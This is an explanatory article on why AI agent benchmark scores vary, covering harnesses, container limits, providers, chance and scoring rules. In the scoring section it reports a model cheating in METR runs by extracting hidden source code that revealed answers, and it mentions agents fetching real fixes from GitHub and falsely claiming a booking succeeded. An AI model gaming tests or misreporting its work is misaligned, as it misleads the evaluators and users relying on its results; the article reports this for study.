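# Reproducibility and openness in AI agent benchmarks

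## How does an agent's work become a benchmark score?

A benchmark for AI agents is a set of tasks and the software that runs them and turns the results into a score. An agent here is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser and reacting to what they return. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank systems by them. But two teams can test the same model on the same benchmark and publish different scores, and an outsider often cannot find out why. The evaluation pipeline is everything between the choice of tasks and the published score, and almost any part of it can change the score.

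Much of the research on this problem deals with three families of benchmarks.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects on GitHub, and counted a task as solved when a system's change to the code passed the project's tests. The best model of 2023 solved under 2% of these tasks. The best-known version of the benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that human annotators checked. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had a top score of 97% in September 2026.

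Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a task, such as compiling a program or configuring a system, then runs tests on the result. Its maintainers revise it often. Snorkel AI, one of its sponsors, dates the first version (80 tasks) to May 2025 and version 4.0 (66 tasks) to August 2026.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests the agent in a customer-service role. The agent talks to a customer played by a second language model, and it passes if the company's database ends in the right state and its replies contain the required facts. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) let the simulated customer use tools too. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added document search and voice calls, and *τ^τ-Bench* (2026) focuses on the construction of agents.

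### One task from start to finish

Suppose a small Python date library crashes when a user asks for the date one year after 29 February 2024. A benchmark author wants to know whether agents can fix this bug.

The author starts with the task text, in this case a short bug report that gives the right answer, 28 February 2025. Without that date, an agent could reasonably return 1 March and fail a test that requires 28 February. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a similar fault from an audit of Terminal-Bench, where tests could check for a script at a file path that the instructions never gave.

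The next part is the environment, where the agent acts. For coding tasks this is usually a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system. Here it holds the library's code, a particular version of Python and a fixed allowance of memory. The task author also writes tests and a reference solution, neither of which the agent sees. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) lists the same parts for each Terminal-Bench task: an instruction, a container, tests and a worked solution.

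A language model only produces text, so it needs software to connect it to the container. This software, called the agent harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), supplies the model's prompts and tools and controls when the run stops. Suppose the harness offers a command line and a file editor, and stops when the model calls a "finish" tool or after 30 minutes. It sends the bug report to the model. The model replies with a command that searches the code for the faulty function. The harness runs the command in the container, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. After perhaps twenty calls, the model has edited one file, run a quick check and called "finish". Model output is partly random, so a second attempt may use different commands from the start.

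The full record of the attempt is called a rollout. The agent may well end it by saying that the bug is fixed, but a grader that checks the final state does not use that message. In the date example, the final state is the edited file. Anthropic illustrates the distinction with a flight-booking agent, which can tell the customer that the flight is booked when the database contains no reservation.

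The grader copies that file into a clean container and runs the tests. One test, which covers 29 February, failed before the repair. Fifty others passed before it and must still pass. If any test fails, the whole attempt fails. This mix of tests is close to that in SWE-bench, where Jimenez and colleagues required each task to have at least one test that failed before the human repair and passed after it. A median of 51 further tests per task check that the rest of the program still works.

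Passing tests is only a stand-in for the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, name two conditions for a good stand-in. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability under test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent solved the task.

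Then comes the arithmetic. Let the benchmark have 100 tasks, with five attempts at each. On the date task the agent passes three times and fails once, and once the container runs out of memory and the attempt dies. If the benchmark counts the dead attempt as a failure, the task contributes 3/5, or 0.60. If it throws the attempt out, the task contributes 3/4, or 0.75. The published score is the average of these fractions:

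score = (1/n) × Σ (cₜ / kₜ)

Here n is the number of tasks, cₜ the number of successes on task t, and kₜ the number of attempts at that task that count. Excluding one crashed attempt on one task raises the total by only 0.15 of a percentage point, but if every task had the same record, excluding the crashes would raise the score from 60% to 75%. The leaderboard row lists the names of the model and the harness, a percentage, and perhaps a margin of error and a date, but not the crash.

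### What a leaderboard row measures

A multiple-choice test has far fewer parts than an agent benchmark. GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of 198 science questions with four options each, needs a prompt, a reply, and one function that compares the letter in the reply with the answer key. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, found that popular evaluation libraries still differ in how they word the prompt and in their sampling settings, which control how random the output is. Scores for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss ranged only from 74% to 80% across settings, a spread that chance could explain on so few questions.

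On an agent benchmark, each reply feeds into the next prompt, so a small early difference can grow. Whether the work is graded at all can also depend on what the agent does. Liu (2026) points out in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that τ-bench computes a result only once a conversation formally ends, which happens when the agent calls certain tools or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. A harness that ends conversations in some other way can leave finished work ungraded.

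A score on such a benchmark is therefore a function of at least six things:

score = F(model, harness, environment, budget, task set, scoring rule)

The budget limits the time, tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and money that each attempt may use. The scoring rule specifies the grader, how to treat failed runs and how to average the results.

*HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing agents on particle-physics problems, describes scoring in terms of probability. Everything the tester fixes in advance forms a configuration C, which determines a probability distribution over rollouts. Each attempt draws one rollout, r ~ p(r | C), and a rubric R converts it into credit, S = R(r). C includes the model and also the provider, the company whose servers run the model, because two providers can configure the same advertised model differently.

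A published score is therefore an estimate from a limited number of runs. Scores can vary widely between runs, depending on the task. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested 432 configurations of an agent on each of four scientific tasks, varying the instructions, time limit and model, among other things. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

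The command that starts a Terminal-Bench run specifies the version of the task set, the service that hosts the containers, the harness, the model and the number of attempts per task. It passes these inputs to Harbor, the evaluation framework that runs the tasks, stores the records and calls the grader. But the command doesn't fully describe the run. For its Terminal-Bench 2.1 result, *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also reports the exact release of the harness, three sampling settings, a cap of 65,536 output tokens per request and a five-hour limit. It reports three attempts per task, but its comparison includes the official leaderboard, whose Terminal-Bench instructions specify five.

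The two best results when Terminal-Bench 3.0 launched in 2026 were 34.4%, from GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, and 33.8%, from Fable 5 in the Claude Code harness. Because both the model and the harness differ, we can't tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from each. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 both ran in Claude Code, so the 12.7-point gap between them is much better evidence about the models. The gap might be different in another harness, which could suit one of the models better.

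To compare models, evaluators usually hold the harness fixed. SWE-bench has a leaderboard view that shows results for models run in the same very simple harness, mini-SWE-agent. But the harness has changed. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's text, version 2 uses a formal tool-calling interface, and the maintainers warn that scores from the two are not necessarily comparable. Comparisons with a shared harness used to be rare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which presents the HAL leaderboard, covered nine benchmarks and nine models. It found that earlier work had run four or more of those models in the same harness on only two of the benchmarks.

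A fixed harness may understate what a model can do. Epoch AI recommends using a standard harness to compare models and using leading commercial products to find the limits of current ability. In both cases, the result describes the model and harness together. Epoch AI considers the choice of harness the largest influence within the benchmark setup.

### Three meanings of "reproducible"

An outsider who doubts a row can do three different things about it, and people call all of them reproduction.

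The most demanding option is to re-run the agent on the tasks. This requires the task set, the environment, the right version of the harness, the budget, the grader, the averaging rule and access to the same model. It also costs money. The six best runs on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard cost between $134 and $2,059 each, and the 21,730 rollouts in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cost about $40,000.

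Some of the things that determine a score also change over time. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2026) had frozen the container images for version 2.0, but the tasks could reach the internet, and for nine of the 89 tasks something outside the container later changed. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) adds that companies change the models behind their interfaces and that software libraries change too. Because attempts vary at random, even a perfect re-run should match the old score only to within a margin of error.

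Scoring stored rollouts again, or re-grading, usually costs much less than rerunning the agent. An outsider needs the rollouts, the grader, and the tests or reference answers. A transcript may not be enough, because rerunning the date library's tests requires the edited file or a record complete enough to rebuild it. Terminal-Bench 3.0 saves the files an agent leaves and grades them in a separate container, so its maintainers can apply a corrected test to old attempts. If the grader is ordinary code and nobody has changed it, the result should match exactly. Liu argues that re-grading with a changed grader is a new measurement, which can have its own errors.

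Finally, an outsider can recompute the published score from released results, using only a spreadsheet with a line for every attempt and the averaging rule. Failed runs are the most likely to be missing. Masters and colleagues inspected 50 popular repositories of training and evaluation code and found that none reported, alongside the headline score, how many runs had failed, crashed or dropped out.

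These checks catch different faults. Recomputing can reveal an error in the average but relies on the recorded passes and fails, which re-grading checks. If the container had too little memory, however, the stored attempts are already affected, and re-grading them will return the same low score. A re-run with enough memory would reveal the problem, though a changed score alone would not identify memory as the cause. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which builds agent tasks from equipment logs, supports re-grading stored rollouts and adds checks on two earlier steps by repeating the task selection and rebuilding the reference answers from the source data.

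Terminal-Bench uses its version numbers to make a similar division. Since version 4.0, testers must re-run the agent when the first digit changes, but they can re-grade old attempts when the second changes. When the third changes, old results still stand. Version 4.0 required new runs because it removed eight tasks, fixed 19 and changed the agents' time and memory limits.

### Which parts can be open or closed

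Each check draws on different parts of the pipeline, so the word "open" means little until someone specifies which parts are public.

| Part | What an outsider would receive | Checks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Instructions and the exact list of tasks | Re-run; re-grade |
| Answers | Tests, reference solutions or goal states | Re-run; re-grade |
| Environment | Containers, databases, software versions, resource limits | Re-run; re-grade if the grader must rebuild the final state |
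| Harness | Code, prompts, tools, settings, version | Re-run |
| Grader | Code, or the model and prompt that judge the attempt | Re-run; re-grade |
| Averaging rule | Number of attempts, treatment of failures, formula | All three |
| Rollouts | Commands, replies and final files for each attempt | Re-grade |
| Failed runs | A list of crashes, timeouts, retries and exclusions | Recompute; re-grade |

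A pipeline is closed if outsiders cannot inspect or repeat some part that affects the score. A benchmark can publish nearly everything and still be closed at one point. For example, anyone can grade most versions of SWE-bench on their own computer, but they can grade the Multimodal version, whose bug reports include images, only through the SWE-bench team's tool. In an intermediate arrangement, HAL releases its rollouts as encrypted files along with the script that decrypts them. Liu needed nothing else from HAL to recheck its scores.

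Information can be hidden from the agent during a test and still be public. In τ-bench, the agent never sees the customer's instructions or the correct database changes during a conversation, but Yao and colleagues published the code and data.

A benchmark can also be more open than a result on it. Terminal-Bench develops its tasks in public but keeps runs uploaded to its online hub private by default. A company can therefore run a public benchmark with a private harness, keep the rollouts private and publish only a percentage. Outsiders could then read every task but not re-run the agent, re-grade its work or recompute its score.

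## How much can a score change when the model stays the same?

Changing the harness can lower a model's score by nearly 30 percentage points. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in both Codex, OpenAI's own product, and Terminus 2, a plain harness that the benchmark's maintainers wrote. GPT 5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus 2 than in Codex. The largest drop they found was 29.9 points, for GPT 5.4 mini.

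They then repeated the test with time limits up to 32 times as long. The gap closed almost entirely for GPT 5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT 5.4 mini. Most of the difference was therefore due to speed, since the models could do the work in Terminus 2 but often not within the normal limits. At those limits, more than half of all failed attempts in the study were timeouts. A timeout doesn't always mean the work is unfinished. In a separate experiment, described in *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) found that 22 of 81 runs cancelled at the time limit had already produced a correct repair.

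### Is the harness effect usually this large?

Epoch AI reported in 2025 that switching harnesses changed SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) rejects the benchmark as a measure of leading models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a LessWrong post, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found a 22-point gap between two harnesses for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only a 4-point gap across four harnesses for Gemini 3 Pro.

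Most comparisons of this kind rest on one run of each pairing of model and harness, so some of the gap may be luck. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a gap that luck can't explain. The open model Devstral-2, run ten times in each of two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, averaged 63.5% in one and 34.9% in the other.

A poor connection to the benchmark can also lower a harness's score. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a harness that scored 19.1% through a minimal adapter and 73.4% through a full one. In their own experiment, they ran seven models in three widely used harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). They also re-ran every model with nothing changed, which shows how much scores differ by chance.

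On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a re-run typically changed 13% of outcomes between pass and fail. Changing the harness also typically changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, four models were each run with different harnesses, giving twelve comparisons between pairs of harnesses. In eight of them, the data ruled out a score difference of more than 5 points. No harness was consistently the best.

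There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. The likely cause is the cap on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the cap, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not, and it failed 33 of the 34 attempts that ended at the cap. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, but the two were less than 2 points apart on the larger set.

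*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) also found modest score differences, from 0 to 8 points, for two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero, though the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

These results are compatible with the 30-point drop if a harness matters most when it makes the agent hit a limit. On Terminal-Bench the limit was time, and for Qwen in OpenCode it was probably reply length. This may not explain every result, since it doesn't obviously account for OpenCode's lead with DeepSeek. But it suggests that benchmark reports should list the limits on the agent, as well as the harness, alongside each score.

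### Memory and time

Anthropic discovered the effect of hardware when its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores failed to match the official leaderboard. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the mismatch to how Anthropic's servers enforced memory limits. A container has two memory settings, the amount the server reserves for it and the level at which the server kills it. Anthropic had set both to the figure recommended for each task, so a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt that was going well. The leaderboard's hosting service let containers temporarily exceed that figure.

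Anthropic ran one Claude model in one harness on the same tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended figures to no cap. With no cap, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts to 0.5%, and the score rose by 6 points.

Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the score did not detectably change, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, the score rose faster than errors fell, because the agent could now use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. For example, one task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model, and some models start by installing a large set of Python libraries. With little memory, the container crashes during installation, but a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still pass.

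Extra memory therefore makes the test more reliable up to a point, and beyond that makes it easier. The size of the effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory added only 1.54 points to the score.

The container's contents also affect the score. The Chinese developer Z.ai repaired faults in the Terminal-Bench 2.0 containers, such as a missing utility that caused Claude Code to crash. According to a Z.ai report cited by Buchanan and colleagues, these repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

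Official entries to Terminal-Bench 2.0 could not change the time, processor or memory limits, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). This rule keeps entries comparable, but the limits themselves could still be poorly chosen. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's maintainers adopted Anthropic's method of running the tasks with ample resources and then choosing settings that did not affect the results. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely reach.

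### Providers and model settings

Many providers may offer the same open model. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, four times each, with everything else fixed. Scores differed between providers for every model.

Many of the causes were technical faults. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, returned empty replies, or cut replies off below the advertised length. In one case, the reasoning setting was lost between the routing service OpenRouter and Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI counted errors that persisted after retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't usually do. The score differences therefore include service failures as well as wrong answers, but an evaluator who doesn't check the logs would publish scores that mix the two in the same way.

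The interface, the format in which the harness and the model exchange messages, can affect scores even when the provider is the model's own developer. In reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI put the gain from its newer Responses interface at up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, and MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers copy. Both companies have an interest in showing their models at their best, and the second figure is large enough that I would want to see someone else repeat it.

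Sampling settings can matter just as much, though not for every model. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, an open coding model, averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero. Lowering Devstral-2's temperature from 0.2 to zero in the same harness made no detectable difference.

### Missing tasks

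OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems, which Epoch AI cites as an example of how hard these environments are to maintain. Suppose a model solves 334 of the 477 tasks, or 70.0%. Its score on the full set would be 66.8% (334/500) if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% (357/500) if it solved them all. The full-set score is probably well inside this range, but readers can't work it out without knowing which tasks are missing.

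Internet access can change the task. In early runs with web access, Liu and Han found that 71% of attempts by the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the project's actual fix from GitHub. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. Two teams could run the same 500 tasks but effectively give different tests if only one allowed internet access.

### Chance

Scores vary even when every setting is the same. In the most thorough measurement, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times for each combination, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The gap between the best and worst of ten runs with the same settings ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance of a run from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

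Setting the temperature to zero did not help. The model should then always pick its most likely next token, but small rounding differences from the hardware and from the way a server groups requests occasionally change which token ranks highest. In one pair of runs at this setting, a model produced the same first 93 tokens about a bug in the web framework Django. One run then continued with a plan to search for a particular class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first searched a single file and eventually put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

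Many of the changes in single-task results between runs cancel out in the total score. In its developers' six runs on a smaller version of SWE-bench, the early coding agent *SWE-agent* (2024) scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, although its results on single tasks changed considerably. Less cancels out when a benchmark has fewer tasks. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), the same model scored from 0.000 to 0.679 out of 1 in different runs, with the software reset to the same state each time.

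A single run can produce a statistically significant result that another run doesn't support. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on their 445 tasks, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a significant gap by a standard test. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

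### Is 80% better than 77%?

Suppose that system A solves 400 of 500 tasks and system B solves 385. The usual measure of uncertainty for a proportion p over n tasks is its standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500), or about 1.8 points, for A and about 1.9 points for B. If we treat the two runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the 3-point gap, from −2.1 to 8.1 points. Because this interval includes negative values, B could well be the better system.

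But A and B attempted the same tasks, and this calculation ignores it. Some tasks are easy for both systems and some are too hard for both. Those tasks tell us nothing about which system is better. Only the disagreements do. Let b be the number of tasks that only A solves, and c the number that only B solves. Then:

difference = (b − c) / n

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In this example b − c must be 15, but the number of disagreements could be small or large:

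| Only A solves | Only B solves | Disagreements | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 77 | 169 | 2.6 points | −2.1 to 8.1 |
| 75 | 60 | 135 | 2.3 points | −1.5 to 7.5 |
| 25 | 10 | 35 | 1.2 points | 0.7 to 5.3 |

The top row assumes that the two systems' successes are independent, and it gives the same answer as the simple formula. In the bottom row, the systems nearly always agree, so the same 3-point lead is fairly good evidence. The middle row is close to the 26% disagreement that Liu and Han found between different models on hard tasks. This calculation requires each system's result on every task, which a leaderboard percentage doesn't provide.

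Pairing results by task makes real differences easier to detect, but most small leads still can't be distinguished from chance. Liu and Han estimate that a paired comparison of two harnesses on 445 tasks would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, it would detect even a 13-point difference only about half the time.

Averaging more runs reduces the error that comes from the agent's randomness. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of nine runs has a standard error of 0.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability takes about nine runs of each system, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 5-point improvement takes two.

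Repeated attempts do not add new tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so five attempts at each make 445 results. For a score of 80%, treating all 445 results as independent gives a standard error of 1.9 points. If an agent always got the same result on the same task, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 4.2 points, based on 89 results. Real agents fall in between. *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* found that treating all attempts as independent made the intervals about half as wide as they should be. With the correction, 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard were small enough to be noise.

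This wider interval is the relevant one for judging whether A would still lead on another set of similar tasks. Someone who cares only about these 89 tasks can ignore the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, but most leaderboard readers care about more than these 89.

### Errors that more runs leave in place

Suppose two laboratories test the same model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. One strictly enforces the memory limits, the other sets none, and neither reports this. Anthropic's experiment suggests their scores would differ by about 6 points. If each laboratory averages 25 runs and the standard deviation of a run is 1.5 points, each average has a standard error of 0.3 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.4. The 6-point difference is then about 14 standard errors, so a reader would wrongly conclude, with great confidence, that one laboratory had tested a better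 model.

Repeating a benchmark run reduces random error because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out. Repetition doesn't remove the effect of a difference in set-up, which shifts every score in the same direction, and the published margin of error doesn't include this effect. Anthropic says of its own results that the usual interval covers 1 to 2 points and that the effect of infrastructure comes on top. It advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations.

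That threshold comes from moderate differences in computing resources, and I think it is too generous for comparisons where the harness, provider and time limit may also differ. Such comparisons are common. In early September 2026, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released major models within a week. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, noted that the published scores seemed to put Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ahead of GPT-6 in agentic coding, with Fable 5.1 far behind. Marie did not believe the ranking, and complained that such results often come with very little information on the harness, prompts, tools or sampling.

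A few differences in set-up are partly random. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because busy servers respond more slowly, though it did not measure the effect. Running a benchmark on several days would average out some of this variation, but not the effect of a fixed memory limit.

### A common harness or each developer's own?

Running every model in the same harness removes harness differences, but developers can reasonably object that customers buy the model and harness together. Someone who pays for OpenAI's coding agent uses the model in Codex, while a Terminus 2 score measures a combination they may never use. If the common harness suits the model badly, the score also understates what the model can do.

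The Terminal-Bench leaderboard for version 2.1 lists six models both ways:

| Model | Developer's own harness | Terminus 2 | Own minus common |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

The leaderboard gives each score a margin of error of 2 to 3 points, so some of these differences may be noise. The developers' harnesses still look better overall, with one large exception. The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. Opus 4.7 leads Gemini 3 Pro by 3.4 points when each model runs in its developer's harness, but trails it by 8.3 points when both run in Terminus 2. A later edition of the Terminal-Bench results shows the same reversal with slightly different scores.

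A common harness gives every model the same tools and prompts, but it is not fully neutral, because some models work better with them than others. Terminal-Bench's maintainers built the original Terminus harness because products such as Claude Code could not run every model, and they kept it simple to avoid favouring any one model.

Using each developer's harness has its own problems. A developer can tune its harness to the benchmark, as Epoch AI warns, which raises the score without improving the product at anything else. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal Bench* page, some of these products also set or adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways that an outside evaluator can't see or correct. And a researcher can learn little about the models themselves from a 5-point difference between two products.

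There is some evidence that the choice of harness matters less for the strongest models. The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) analysed 13 models that the software company Ramp tested in both their own harness and a generic one. The models scored between 9.8 points lower and 3.4 points higher in the generic harness, and those with higher scores on a general intelligence index tended to lose less. Fable 5.2 lost only 0.4 points. But the trend was weak. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same index score, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other lost 0.8.

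Two controlled comparisons found no clear average advantage for a developer's own harness. Arjmandi ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks. The developer's harness scored 1.25 points lower than the neutral one for Opus and 1.25 points higher for GPT-5.5. With so few tasks the intervals are wide, and the one for Opus runs from a 10-point loss to a 7.5-point gain. Liu and Han ran Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks, and Claude Code scored about 2 points higher than both other harnesses. That lead was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Claude Code had no lead on the 45 hardest tasks.

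The developer's harness is the right test for a buyer, and for a buyer in a hurry, the 30-point drop with GPT 5.4 mini is a real difference between two products. A researcher comparing models should prefer a common harness with generous limits, and should be much more confident if the models rank in the same order on a second harness. The buyer also needs to know the cost. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but the pass rate in Claude Code was not detectably higher.

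## How much can the scoring rule change a result?

In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, got three different results from one set of runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model had cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's standard rule counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

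METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% interval around the 71-hour figure runs from 13 to 11,400 hours.

Only the scoring rule differed between the three calculations. On any agent benchmark, the rule has to settle at least six things:

| Part of the rule | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Grade every run, or only runs that end in a recognised way |
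| Success | The right final state, the right sequence of actions, or a list of criteria |
| Partial credit | A fraction, a pass above some threshold, or all-or-nothing |
| Judge | Code, a person, or a language model with a particular prompt |
| Missing results | Count as failures, drop, or re-run |
| Repeated attempts | Average them, require one success, require all, or submit the best |

### Runs without a grade

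Liu notes that when a τ-bench conversation never formally ends and the grader doesn't run, the software usually records the missing grade as a zero, which looks the same as a zero for bad work. For one harness on the HAL leaderboard, Liu found that only about half the runs had been graded.

Suppose agent A passes six of its ten runs, fails two and never receives a grade for the other two. Agent B passes seven runs and fails three.

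| Treatment of ungraded runs | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 6/10 = 60% | 7/10 = 70% | B |
| Drop | 6/8 = 75% | 7/10 = 70% | A |

Agent A could score anywhere from 60% to 80% if its two missing runs were graded, so the record doesn't show which agent did better. Readers wouldn't see this on a leaderboard that prints only the percentages.

More runs would not help, just as they would not help with a difference in set-up. If the proportions stayed the same over 1,000 independent runs each, both leads would be statistically significant, but in opposite directions.

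Neither rule is always right. Counting a run as a failure is unfair to the agent if the evaluator's server crashed, but dropping the run hides a real weakness if the agent got stuck in a loop until time ran out. Dropping runs also inflates the score of an agent that crashes mostly on hard tasks, because those tasks are left out of its average.

Evaluators can at least state their choice. *PatientFlowSynth* (2026), which tests agents on patient charts, keeps every assigned run in the denominator and gives zero to any without a valid submission, including those that hit the turn limit. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), the treatment of a run depends on what caused its outcome. If the test set-up determined the outcome, the evaluators re-run the task on a clean account. If the simulated user made a mistake, they exclude the run from the affected measures.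 This exclusion matters a lot here because an audit of all 1,910 exchanges with the simulated user found 11% of its decisions wrong. If an email task presents its hazard only after the agent writes to someone, and the agent never writes, the evaluators attribute that to the agent. They publish the number of re-runs and exclusions for each configuration.

The choice of denominator complicated a prominent comparison in August 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reported a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified for that model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported 74.9% for GPT-5. Anthropic's figure covered all 500 tasks, while OpenAI left out 23, as it had for o3 and o4-mini. If those 23 counted as failures, GPT-5's score would be about 71.5%, three points behind Opus 4.1. GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 to stay ahead on the full set.

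A 0.4-point lead was not good evidence that either model was better. OpenAI listed the omitted tasks, so anyone with Anthropic's task-by-task results could have compared the two models on the same 477 tasks. Leaving out unreliable tasks was also fairly common. Epoch AI excludes 16 from its own runs and expects the effect to be negligible. For later releases, Anthropic fixed the problem tasks and used all 500.

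### Partial credit and thresholds

Many agent tasks have several criteria, so an agent's score depends on whether the benchmark gives partial credit. Suppose a task has ten criteria and the agent meets each with a probability of 88%, independently of the others. Its average score is 88% with partial credit, but only 28% if it must meet all ten to pass (0.88¹⁰). In practice, an agent that misses one criterion is more likely to miss others, which narrows the gap, but the gap can still be large.

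*EnterpriseGym Corecraft* (2026), a simulated customer-support company, counts a task as solved only if the attempt meets every criterion. Under this strict rule, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both solved fewer than 30% of its tasks. This figure doesn't show whether the typical failure missed one criterion or all of them. All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if one wrong step ruins the work, as when an agent refunds the wrong customer. Partial credit is more useful for telling weak systems apart, though it can reward fragments that nobody could use.

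A benchmark can also give partial scores and then count anything above a threshold as a pass. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets its threshold at 0.75 and tests how much this matters by recomputing its ranking at other values. It compares the rankings using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order and falls as pairs of systems swap places. The ranking changed little for thresholds from 0.70 to 0.80, where the correlation stayed at 0.89 or above. The correlation fell to 0.80 at a threshold of 0.60 and to 0.74 at 0.90. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.74 means that about one pair of systems in eight changes order.

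### The judge and its question

When no program can check the outcome, evaluators often use a language model as the judge, and the wording of its instructions becomes part of the scoring rule. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) used saved runs of two web agents on the same 300 tasks. One agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other used Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They gave a judge model the record of each run and asked either whether the agent had probably succeeded or whether the record supported success. They tried three judge models, and ran two of them both with only the final screenshot and with up to two earlier screenshots added.

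| Judge | Screenshots | Claude's lead if success is probable | Claude's lead if the record must support success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Final only | 8.33 points | 1.33 points |
| Astra | Up to three | 7.00 | 3.33 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Final only | 6.00 | 4.83 |
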